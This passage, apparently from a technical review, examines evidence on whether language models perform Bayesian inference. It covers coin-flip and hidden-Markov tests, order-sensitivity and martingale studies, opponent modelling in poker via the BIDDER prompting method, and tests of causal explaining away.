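Here *h* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, α and β are running counts of heads and tails that start from the prior, and γ discounts everything seen so far. When γ is 1, this is Bayes' rule for a coin whose bias doesn't change. The best-fitting values of γ were all below 1, from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value was 0.88 in the base version and 0.47 after instruction tuning.

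The total weight of all past flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 11 flips at the highest of these values and 1.4 at the lowest. An observer with so short a memory could never become confident about a fixed coin, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the updating is mostly sound. If a player in the two-type betting game discounted log odds with γ at 0.47, even an endless run of raises would only bring the probability of "aggressive" to 0.83, whereas Bayes' rule would take it towards 1. This discount is also stronger than the one Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona examples, under which evidence grows more slowly than under Bayes' rule but without limit.

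However, the coin in this test did change, and an observer who thinks a coin may change is right to discount old flips. The fitted values are therefore compatible with correct updating under the assumption that the coin may change. Fitting γ to long records from a coin that never changes, and that the prompt describes as fixed, would help tell these explanations apart.

The paper also reports almost no correlation between total attention to a stretch of flips and the quality of the forecast. This result does not support a simple version of the weighted-vote account, but total attention is a cruder measure than attention in single heads, which Han and colleagues examined.

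The format of a coin test can also make it easier. In Samanta and colleagues' chat version, each flip arrives in its own message. In one variant, the last message also gives running totals of heads and tails, so a model can forecast from those without having kept track of the flips.

### Hidden states that change

In a hidden Markov model, each observation depends on a hidden state that changes over time, just as an opponent's behaviour may depend on a mood or a card that changes during a game. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on sequences from 234 hidden Markov models they had built, drawing 4,096 sequences from each. These had 2 to 64 hidden states and 2 to 64 possible observations. The language models read between 4 and 2,048 observations and predicted the next one.

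The properties of the process that mattered most were entropy, the amount of randomness in the state changes and observations, and mixing, how quickly the current state stops depending on earlier ones. Dai and colleagues measured mixing with the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.99. For an opponent with two moods who is equally likely to leave either one, a value of 0.5 means a 25% chance of a change on each hand, and 0.99 means a 0.5% chance.

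With low entropy and fast mixing, the models' accuracy reliably came within 2.5 percentage points of the benchmark's and reached at least 95% of its level. With high entropy or slow mixing, they needed much longer records to come this close, or never did. The benchmark was also less accurate in these conditions, so the models' difficulties partly reflect the problem itself. An opponent with long-lasting moods and noisy actions is closer to these harder conditions. The number of hidden states made no difference once entropy was held constant.

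The benchmark that Dai and colleagues call the theoretical optimum only approximates the exact Bayesian forecast. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the single most probable path of hidden states, then forecasts from the last state on that path. This is like choosing the likelier opponent type instead of averaging over both, which affects probabilities more than accuracy. The benchmark also has a large advantage because it uses the true parameters of the process, which a language model has to infer from the sequence.

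In a representative case with eight states and eight observations, Qwen2.5-7B learned faster and more reliably than the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models, even though that algorithm received the correct number of states. Qwen2.5-7B also did better than a method that counts which observation tends to follow which, so it was relying on more than those counts.

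It is harder to judge how much the language models track the hidden state, because they did best when mixing was fast, and tracking adds little then. In those conditions, a predictor with the true parameters that sees only the latest observation does almost as well as the benchmark. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the models behave like spectral learning, a statistical method that predicts observations without separately estimating how states change or what each state emits. They base this on similar trends in accuracy, not on evidence from inside the networks. If the conjecture is right, a model could forecast a changing opponent well without explicitly estimating how the opponent's moods change or how each mood affects its behavior.

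They also tested how well the language model predicted the choices of real animals. In one experiment, mice saw a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to choose a side. After more than 1,000 trials of context, the language model predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy on average, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. In the other experiment, rats received no stimulus and had to learn from rewards whose probabilities kept drifting. A longer record barely improved the language model's predictions, which remained much less accurate than those of a specialised model. An opponent who learns during a game is more like the rats than the mice.

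### Forecasts that depend on the model's own continuations

By 2024, several papers had described in-context learning as approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested that idea with a property that holds whatever the model's prior. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian's forecast of the next observation equals the forecast of any later one:

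$$P(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \quad \text{for every } k \geq 1$$

This is the martingale property. The right-hand side averages over everything the forecaster might generate between now and step *n* + *k*. If the forecaster continues the record with its own guesses, its forecast can change in any single run but must stay the same on average.

The two-type player shows why. After raise, raise, call, raise, this player forecasts a raise at 0.638. If the player simulates the next action and it is a raise, the posterior for "aggressive" goes up and the new forecast is 0.671. If it is a call, the forecast falls to 0.580. The average, weighted by how often the player simulates each action, is

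$$0.638 \times 0.671 + 0.362 \times 0.580 \approx 0.638$$

The same holds for any exchangeable Bayesian predictor. De Finetti's theorem implies that such a predictor acts as if a hidden parameter were drawn once and every observation then depended only on that parameter. Each forecast averages over the same posterior, so every future observation has the same probability distribution given the record. A simulated action comes from the player's existing beliefs, so it adds no information about the opponent. If a model's average forecast shifts when its own output is added to its input, the model is using that output as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

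A model can satisfy the property without making exact Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data, although violating it rules them out. The raw frequency rule, for example, satisfies it. After three raises and a call, the rule gives the next raise a probability of 0.75, and its average forecast after one simulated action is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. The decaying counts from the coin-flip study also satisfy the property, by similar algebra, even though they give recent flips more weight and so depend on order.

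Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt described how the data arose and listed *n* observations, such as coin flips written as ones and zeros. The model then generated *m* more. They repeated this 200 times per setting and checked whether the average of the generated values changed between the first and second half, and whether each value was as closely related to the next value as to later ones. They ran a true Bayesian predictor through the same procedure to find the range of results that chance alone would produce.

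In the coin test, with 50 flips in the prompt and 25 generated, most models stayed within the Bayesian range. GPT-4 was the main exception, for coins with a 30% or 50% chance of a one. When the models generated 100 flips instead, more models fell outside the range. In an extra run with 100 flips in the prompt and 1,000 generated, the open models drifted steadily towards ones.

The other experiments gave less favourable results. In one, the data came from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and a variance of 1. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, even on short continuations, though the models often appeared to satisfy it when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 failed a different check, as its numbers had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian's forecasts must have a variance above 1, because they combine the noise in each draw with uncertainty about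 the mean. In the remaining experiment, the prompt listed whether each patient had a fever and whether they had an invented disease, which was present in 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the rest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian range.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as the record of flips grew. They estimated this uncertainty from how much the share of ones varied between generated sequences. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the record was short. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

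The only instruction-tuned models in the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. GPT-3.5 and the largest GPT-3 are otherwise similar, so instruction tuning may have made predictions less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on sequences like those in the tests improved its results, but the model still failed some checks.

Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is a fair conclusion about exact prediction on exchangeable data by the models they tested. It doesn't apply directly to every Bayesian theory. For instance, Xie and colleagues' idealised predictor assumes hidden Markov models, whose data are not exchangeable in general. The results also don't show how much the violations worsen the models' predictions.

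### The cost of a forecast that depends on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that transformers aren't exact Bayesian predictors, because changing the order of exchangeable examples changes the forecast. They ask how much worse this makes the forecasts.

They measure this with code length, *L*, which is the log loss in bits (−log₂ *q* for an outcome that the forecaster gave probability *q*), added up over a sequence. The excess code length is what a model *Q* pays beyond a Bayesian reference *B*. If the data really do come from the process that *B* describes, then

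$$\mathbb{E}[L(Q) - L(B)] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_t \,\|\, q_t)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q) = \sum_z b(z) \log_2 \frac{b(z)}{q(z)}$$

where *b* and *q* are the two forecasts at step *t*. Each KL term is the expected extra loss at one step, so the excess code length is the cumulative KL divergence. After raise, raise, call, raise, if the two-type player's forecast is correct, add-one smoothing costs an extra 0.003 bits on the next action and the raw frequency rule costs an extra 0.04. If the data come from some other process, the identity has an additional term, and a model can even do better than the reference.

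A further result separates the cost of order from other errors. Suppose that *g* is one of several orders in which a prompt could list the same examples, and that $\bar q$ is the model's forecast averaged over those orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \geq 0$$

The left side is the average excess loss from using a single order. The term *J* is the part of that loss that averaging over orders would remove, and it is zero only if order does not affect the forecast.

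For a coin test with 256 flips in the prompt, Chlon and colleagues report an excess loss of 0.020 bits on the next flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. These figures are for forecasts mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast, so that no outcome had zero probability and therefore infinite loss. The unmodified forecasts could score somewhat better or worse.

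An excess of 0.020 bits is small, but the differences behind it can still change a decision. Suppose the correct forecast of a raise is 0.64, and a model forecasts 0.56 when the record is in one order and 0.72 when it is in another. The average forecast is right, so the whole excess of 0.020 bits comes from *J*. The trap from the earlier example is better than the sure chip only if the chance of a raise is above 0.60, so the model's forecast favours the sure chip with the first order and the trap with the second.

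Chlon and colleagues also asked whether a simple frequency rule would explain the forecasts equally well. Their Bayesian reference adds half an imaginary observation of each outcome to the counts. After four flips, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts, averaged over the orders of the flips, were 0.134 bits closer to this reference than to the raw frequency of heads. The difference shrank to 0.007 bits by 16 flips and vanished by 256, because by then the two rules give nearly the same forecast. The models' good predictions at 256 flips therefore can't show that they predict in a Bayesian way.

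The comparison with add-one smoothing was even less decisive, with small differences that changed sign between settings. This is unsurprising because add-one smoothing is itself a Bayesian forecast. These tests therefore favour some form of smoothing over raw frequencies, but they can't show whether a model computes a posterior or just keeps two counts.

Regression gives better evidence that models do more than make a point estimate. Chlon and colleagues gave models pairs of numbers and had them predict a digit of the next output. A Bayesian forecast becomes wider when the new input is unlike the earlier ones, while the ordinary least-squares forecast they used for comparison keeps the same width. After four examples, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the least-squares one in 95% of cases, by 0.65 bits on average. But it was still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast,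 so the match was far from exact.

To find the source of order sensitivity, Chlon and colleagues changed the information a transformer receives about each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts varied about 21 times less between orders, but its loss rose slightly. The same change made predictions much worse in a task where the first example was meant to matter most, so order sensitivity is useful except when the order is arbitrary.

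In the coin task, they also copied part of the model's activations from a prompt with one set of counts into a prompt with another. This restored over 85% of the difference in the model's output, while random changes of similar size did almost nothing. The result shows that the model uses the counts, which both a Bayesian rule and a simple counting rule would need.

The order of the input affects the loss more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.003 bits per question. When questions came with up to 60 pieces of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B. A long list of observations about an opponent could resemble either case.

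### From one forecast to a simulated game

Both sets of results can be true because the tests measure different things. Falck and colleagues test coherence, meaning whether a model's forecasts stay the same on average when it continues the record itself. Chlon and colleagues score one forecast at a time, on records that the model didn't write. Unlike a model's own output, real observations keep correcting its errors.

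A small bias can matter much more when a model simulates an opponent than when it predicts a real one. Suppose that a model discounts old actions with γ = 0.88, like the base Llama-3.1-8B, and always sets the probability of a raise one percentage point above the running frequency of raises. Against a real opponent who raises half the time, the bias adds only about 0.0003 bits per action to the model's log loss. But if the model simulates the opponent, the extra raises it generates increase its later forecasts. After 100 simulated actions, the forecast will have risen by about 12 percentage points.

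The error in a single forecast is therefore the more relevant measure for choosing one move from a real record, unless the forecast is close to the point where the best response changes. Coherence on the model's own continuations matters more when it simulates an opponent several moves ahead. Longer sequences are also more likely to go wrong. Falck and colleagues kept most of their sequences short partly because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step ones.

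In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rock-paper-scissors to test inference and simulation separately. In sixteen of the possible strategies, a player chose each move independently with fixed probabilities, such as half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors. In another three, the player chose the move that would copy, beat or lose to the opponent's last move. The models received the full list of strategies and a record of 100 to 1,000 rounds, and had to name each player's strategy.

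A simple program that chose the strategy with the highest likelihood was right every time, even with 100 rounds. The language models made mistakes, and often made more when the record was longer. As the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on reactive players and from 87% to 66% on the others. For a Bayesian, more rounds would normally strengthen the case for the right strategy. The fall may reflect trouble reading and counting in a long text as much as trouble weighing evidence, although putting the record in a table didn't consistently help.

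Wang and colleagues then showed four models 1,000 rounds of play between a reactive player and one who chose moves with fixed probabilities, and asked them to name both strategies and simulate the next 1,000 rounds. In a separate check, the models predicted only the next move, always from the true record, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect later predictions.

| Model | Named both strategies correctly | Next move correct, all cases | Next move correct when the strategy was named correctly |
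|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 18% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 78% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 54.2% | 70.0% |

DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini often failed to apply a strategy they had correctly named. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 could usually apply it when given the true record, so Wang and colleagues attribute part of these two models' remaining error in simulation to the difficulty of following a rule over a long sequence. The GPT-5 models ran at a low reasoning setting, and the prompt discouraged repetitive sequences, which may have hurt their performance on some rules.

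However, the errors didn't compound. The stronger models followed the rules slightly less well over the early rounds and then levelled off, while the weaker ones followed them poorly from the start. These rules depend only on the previous round, so a wrong move doesn't make it harder to tell what the rule requires later. By contrast, every simulated mistake affects later estimates of an opponent's raise rate.

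A simulated player can match the true player's move frequencies while following the wrong strategy. Of 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 42% still came within 0.02 of the true player's frequencies of rock, paper and scissors. For example, a player who copies an opponent's last move ends up with nearly the same frequencies as that opponent. Comparing only frequencies would not show that the simulated player no longer reacts to anyone, which someone planning several moves ahead needs to know.

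Models found rules harder to apply when they depended on more of the past. When the reactive players' rules depended on the last two rounds, DeepSeek Reasoner still identified most players but less often followed their rules exactly. In another test, each symbol in a sequence of As, Bs and Cs depended on up to eight earlier ones. When it depended on eight, most models made much less use of the earlier symbols, while a program that counted patterns in the same prompt remained fairly stable. Supplying the exact transition probabilities didn't reliably fix this, so part of the difficulty lies in applying a known rule.

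## Treating an opponent's actions as effects of a hidden cause

BIDDER is a prompting method that has a language model name an opponent's hidden state and then plan around it. *Enhancing Language Model Rationality with Bi-Directional Deliberation Reasoning* introduced the method in July 2024, with the same lead author as the paper on K-Level Reasoning. The method treats the opponent's past actions as effects of the hidden state. The paper states that a language model "can be regarded as an implicit Bayesian inference model" that works back from the actions to the state. The coin and rock-paper-scissors tests compared the models' answers with known correct ones. BIDDER's tests measure how much the model wins, which makes it harder to judge how good the inference was.

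### From the opponent's record to a move

BIDDER uses several prompts for each decision. In its general form, the first prompt lists the opponent's actions and the possible hidden states, and the model selects the most likely state. The next prompt repeats the actions and adds the selected state, and the model selects the opponent's most likely next action. A program uses these predictions to explore what could follow from each of the player's legal moves. It searches one, two or three steps ahead, and stops early if the hand ends or the dealer reveals a new card.

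Another prompt has the model estimate the player's payoff for each action on a scale from 0 to 1. The program adds up these estimates along each explored path τ:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \beta^k\, r(s_{t+k})$$

Here *r* is the estimated payoff at step *k*, *T* is the number of steps, and β reduces the weight of later steps. An action's score is the highest total among the paths that begin with it. Finally, the model receives the record, the inferred state and the scores, and chooses a move.

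The poker version is narrower than the general design. The paper gives an opponent's strategy as an example of a hidden state, but the poker prompt has the model rate the relative strength of each player's hand from 1 to 5, using only public information. This rating doesn't represent whether the opponent is aggressive or cautious. In the other test, a negotiation, the hidden state is how much the opponent values each item, from 1 to 10.

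Neither version gives the model a prior or likelihoods for the hidden state, or asks it to report how probable each state is. The negotiation version asks it to estimate the chance that the opponent will accept an offer, but only after it has settled on the opponent's values. The model must supply the prior and likelihoods from its general knowledge and return only its best guess of the state. If it performs a Bayesian calculation, none of it is visible.

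### What the winnings can show

The poker test used two-player Limit Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five community cards with the opponent. The rules fix the size of each raise and limit the number of raises. The researchers generated 100 games, made strong hands more common than usual, and paired each game with a version in which the players swapped hands.

The experiments compared BIDDER with direct prompting, which asks only for an action; chain of thought, which has the model reason in writing first; and Reflexion, which has the model check and revise its answer. The opponents were a player that acted at random, one that followed simple rules about hand strength, and four programs that had learned or computed a strategy. The table gives average chips per game.

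| Opponent | Direct | Chain of thought | Reflexion | BIDDER, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 2.47 |
| Hand-strength rules | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| CFR | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 3.39 |
| DQN | −0.30 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| DMC | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Deep CFR | −0.30 | −0.64 | −0.53 | 1.44 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1.59 |

BIDDER also averaged 1.53 chips when it planned one step ahead and 1.21 when it planned three steps ahead, so planning further didn't help much.

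Neither the main text nor the appendix compares the inferred ratings with the opponents' actual cards or reports a run of BIDDER without the inference step. The results against individual opponents offer a partial check. The random player's actions don't depend on its cards, so every action has a likelihood ratio of 1 and reveals nothing about the hand. Yet BIDDER won 1.61 more chips than direct prompting against this player, above its average gain of 1.33. That improvement must have come from something other than reading the player's actions. Against the player who followed hand-strength rules, whose actions reveal the most about its cards, the gain was only 0.06. No method won much from that player, so there may have been little to gain.

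More frequent raising is a likelier explanation. The paper reports that BIDDER raised far more often than direct prompting, which mostly called and checked. Frequent raising pays off against an opponent who sometimes folds at random, and it wins larger pots with strong hands, which the researchers had made more common than usual. The scoring formula may also encourage raising, because every estimated payoff is at least zero. Extra steps therefore can't lower a path's total, and a raise can prolong a path that a fold would end.

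A similar problem affects the paper's measure of rationality, which is the share of decisions that match those of Deep CFR, a program that approximates equilibrium play. BIDDER matched 59% of the time, direct prompting 5% and random play 34%. But direct prompting won more chips than random play, which lost 0.87 per game on average, so a low match rate doesn't imply poor play. Deep CFR is also a doubtful standard because it lost 1.44 chips per game to BIDDER, and an equilibrium strategy for a two-player game of this kind shouldn't lose on average over both seats. The extra strong hands changed the game, which may partly explain the loss.

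The results have no error bars. Deep CFR averaged −0.67 against itself, although identical players who swap hands should come out about even unless their seats matter. Differences of half a chip against a single opponent are therefore weak evidence. The paper also doesn't name the language model, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

In the negotiation test, two players divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. The paper reports the highest average score for BIDDER, 22.6, though its scores against the five opponents average 22.1. Chain of thought scored 21.8. These averages cover only games that ended in a deal, and BIDDER reached one in 60% of its games. Players get nothing without a deal, and counting those games as zero lowers BIDDER's average to about 13.9, compared with 16.1 for chain of thought and 17.3 for Monte Carlo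 tree search, which always reached a deal.

Only 13% of BIDDER's deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could have gained without a loss to the other, compared with 29% to 32% for the other methods. A player who knows what the opponent values should be good at finding trades that improve its own share without making the opponent worse off. The low figure suggests that the model inferred those values poorly or used them poorly.

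The winnings show that the whole sequence of prompts made one model play more profitable poker against most of these opponents, but not that inferring the opponent's state contributed. Since the researchers dealt the cards, they could check the ratings directly. They could also replace each rating with a random one, and separately with the true one. If the model won as many chips with random ratings, the inference step would not be contributing to its winnings.

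### The cost of keeping only the likeliest state

Even an accurate choice of the likeliest state can lead to a bad move. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the opponent has a weak hand. A bluff wins one chip against a weak hand and loses three against a strong one, and giving up costs nothing further. A player who keeps only the likeliest state assumes that the hand is weak and values the bluff at +1. Its actual expected value is

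$$0.55 \times 1 - 0.45 \times 3 = -0.80$$

The bluff is profitable only if the chance of a weak hand is above 75%. When the chance is between 50% and 75%, a player who keeps only the more likely state will bluff and lose money on average. Such a player will also undervalue information. If a small bet costing 0.2 chips would reveal whether the opponent's hand is weak, making that bet first and bluffing only against a weak hand is worth 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 chips, but a player who is already sure that the hand is weak sees no reason to make the small bet.

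The problem gets worse when a second prompt selects the most likely action in the most likely state. Suppose the opponent has a 55% chance of holding a weak hand and a 45% chance of holding a strong one, and folds to a bet 60% of the time with a weak hand and 10% of the time with a strong one. The plan then assumes a fold, because that is the most likely action with a weak hand. But the overall chance of a fold is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.375, so the opponent will probably stay in the hand.

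A method that uses a language model can avoid this loss. Zhang and colleagues' formula for K-Level Reasoning averages over possible strategies, and other prompts have the model keep several hypotheses about an opponent. BIDDER could prompt the model for the probability of each state, estimate the payoff of each action in every state, and have the program average the payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. With five possible ratings, this would take up to five times as many payoff estimates.

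In practice the loss may be smaller than in these examples. Later prompts include the history of the game, so the model can still account for other possible states. A rating of 3 can also express some uncertainty, although it doesn't distinguish a hand that is surely average from one that is either very strong or very weak, a difference that matters a great deal to someone considering a bluff. Keeping only the most likely state loses almost nothing if its posterior is already close to 1, or if the same move is best in every state.

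### When causal knowledge helps

Calling the opponent's actions "effects" doesn't change the calculation, because Bayes' rule uses only priors and likelihoods. It also applies when the hypothesis doesn't cause the evidence. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, although neither causes the other. In the earlier game with two types of opponent, each raise multiplies the odds of "aggressive" by 7/3 whether aggressiveness causes raises or is only correlated with them.

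Causal knowledge is useful when an action has several possible causes. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious, and either type has a 20% chance of a strong hand. An aggressive opponent raises 80% of the time with any hand, while a cautious one raises 80% of the time with a strong hand but only 10% of the time with a weak one. The opponent now raises.

| Type | Hand | Prior | Chance of a raise | Posterior after a raise |
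|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Strong | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Aggressive | Weak | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Cautious | Strong | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Cautious | Weak | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The two aggressive rows add up to 0.77, so the raise increases the probability of "aggressive" from 0.50 to 0.77. Then the opponent shows a strong hand. Only the two rows with strong hands remain possible, and they are equally likely, so the probability of "aggressive" returns to 0.50. The strong hand explains the raise, so the raise is no longer evidence about the opponent's style. If the opponent had shown a weak hand, the probability would have risen to 0.89.

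Psychologists call this pattern explaining away. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) defines it for two causes of one effect:

$$P(C_1 = 1 \mid E = 1) > P(C_1 = 1 \mid E = 1,\, C_2 = 1)$$

In the poker example, *C*₁ is an aggressive style, *C*₂ is a strong hand and *E* is the raise, so the inequality is 0.77 > 0.50. Style and hand strength are independent before the raise, but learning about the raise makes them dependent.

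The same link creates a difficulty for BIDDER, whose poker prompt includes a question about the opponent's hand but none about their style. After the raise, the chance of a strong hand is 0.67 if the opponent is cautious but only 0.20, no higher than before, if the opponent is aggressive. The model therefore has to assume something about style to interpret a raise. The opponent's previous hands could inform that assumption, because their style may stay the same even though the cards change every hand.

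Explaining away is a better test of inference than a forecast based on the number of raises. Add-one smoothing counts a raise the same whether the opponent then shows a strong hand or a weak one. A model that treats both the hand and the opponent's style as causes of the raise should revise its estimate of the style once the cards are shown.

Whether seeing a strong hand makes "aggressive" more or less likely depends on how the two causes combine. Suppose instead that the opponent raises 80% of the time when aggressive *and* holding a strong hand, and 10% of the time otherwise. A raise then increases the probability of "aggressive" to 0.71, and seeing a strong hand increases it further, to 0.89. A model that had only learned that one cause makes another less likely would get this case wrong. Bayes' rule handles both cases, but supplying the right probabilities requires knowing how style and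 cards produce a raise.

Causal knowledge is also useful when the player's own move affects what the opponent does. Suppose the opponent folds to 80% of raises when the community cards (the board) look dangerous and to 20% when they look harmless, and that the two kinds of board are equally common. In the past, the player raised on 90% of dangerous boards and 10% of harmless ones. In a record that lists only raises and responses, the opponent folded to 74% of raises. If the player starts raising on every board, the opponent will fold only 50% of the time. A bluff that wins two chips after a fold and loses three otherwise would therefore lose an average of 0.50 chips, although the record would suggest an average gain of 0.70.

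Causal researchers write the first quantity as *P*(fold | raise) and the second as *P*(fold | do(raise)), where "do" means the player raises regardless of what usually prompts a raise. BIDDER needs the second whenever its program tries out a hypothetical move, but a model that only continues past patterns would supply the first.

### The sources for BIDDER's causal claim

The BIDDER paper justifies its causal approach by stating that earlier research has shown language models to be good at recognising causal relationships in context, but neither of the two works it cites in support tests this.

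In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote series of numbers as strings of digits and had models such as GPT-3 and Llama-2 continue them. The forecasts were often as good as those of purpose-built methods. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias toward simple and repetitive patterns, which suits seasonal data, and to their ability to represent several possible outcomes at once. Extending a seasonal pattern, such as one in wine sales, does not require identifying its cause.

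The other source is Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning, which concerns whether an idealised predictor can identify the concept shared by a set of examples. The concept helps generate the text, so one could call it a cause. But neither the proof nor the experiments address whether a model can tell causes from correlations or weigh two causes of the same event.

The claim's wording is closer to *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, which the BIDDER paper doesn't cite. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) cites that work for the view that large models have learned to infer causes, and contrasts it with the view that they only match patterns. A model that argues well about causes in familiar subjects still might not infer a particular opponent's cards from a few bets, so BIDDER would still need its own test.

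### Tests of explaining away

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested explaining away in four models and compared them with 48 students from an earlier study. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect. For example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion could each cause high social mobility. Given the states of some variables, the models and students rated the likelihood of another from 0 to 100. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead judged one cause more likely when the other was present.

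In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. They measured explaining away as the drop in one cause's judged probability when the other cause was present rather than absent. In the poker example, the drop is 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39. The drop was about 0.1 for the students and larger for most models. Most models also judged the two causes to be independent when they had no information about the effect, which people often fail to do.

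There were no exact right answers, because the problems didn't state how common or how strong each cause was. Dettki and colleagues therefore fitted a small causal model to each participant's answers:

$$P(\text{no effect} \mid \text{both causes present}) = (1-m_1)(1-m_2)(1-b)$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If a cause is absent, its factor drops out of the product. The formula fitted most language models well. Most models had higher values of *m* and lower values of *b* than the students did, so they attributed the effect almost entirely to the listed causes.

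This tendency could make a model overconfident about an opponent. In the poker example, a cautious player with a weak hand still raises 10% of the time, perhaps out of boredom or as a bluff. If a model treated that chance as zero, one raise with a weak hand would make it certain that the opponent was aggressive, when the correct probability is 0.89. Bayesian updating can't lower a probability of 1, so a model that updated this way would stay certain whatever the opponent did next.

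To check whether the models relied on familiar content, the researchers replaced the names of the variables with random strings of letters and digits. In other versions, they added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every condition. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many other models, but asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. A long record of poker hands also contains many irrelevant details, so written reasoning may help there.

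These results are good evidence that many models can explain away one cause with another when the prompt describes both causes and how they act. BIDDER's poker prompt leaves out style, so a model would have to supply that cause itself.

More recent models also do well on questions with exact answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn et al., 2026) tested models using CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities. On 1,200 explaining-away questions, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.3% correctly with reasoning and 97.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B answered 15.4% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its errors were systematic.

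However, Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, including their length, their first few probabilities and the presence of words such as "increase". It got 92.2% of explaining-away questions right, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model works out how the causes interact.

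### Reasoning about causes or repeating what texts say

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) raises a more general objection. It argues that language models answer causal questions by reciting causal facts from their training text. A person could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains or by reading it in an encyclopedia. On this view, language models learn such facts only by reading them, so they answer a causal question correctly only if the answer was in their training text and the question's wording prompts them to recite it.

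The argument is partly a reply to the theorem that observations can't settle what would happen after an intervention unless one adds causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues point out that texts often state these assumptions outright, so a model trained only on text can pick them up as ordinary correlations between words. They acknowledge that proving their conjecture would require tracing the causal facts in the training data, which they consider infeasible or nearly so.

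Their own tests used 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right without worked examples in the prompt and 100% with them. GPT-4 got every question right without examples, but the researchers warn that an earlier version of the questions may have been in its training data. GPT-3's score with examples is also harder to interpret, because a model can copy the form of the argument from them.

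Yu and Zhou tested the objection by replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with X₁ and X₂, without changing the underlying problem. For five models with up to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine larger models lost 6.7 percentage points on average. The drop was greatest for topics on which people hold strong causal beliefs, and reached 21.3 points for vaccines in the smaller models. The change made almost no difference when the original questions already used invented words.

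Placeholder names didn't lower the smaller models' accuracy on explaining-away questions, but it was only 54.5% to begin with, so it had little room to fall. The test also required immediate answers, so it may understate what the models could work out in writing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) argues that models can encode the direction of a causal relationship and still fail to express it in a yes-or-no answer.

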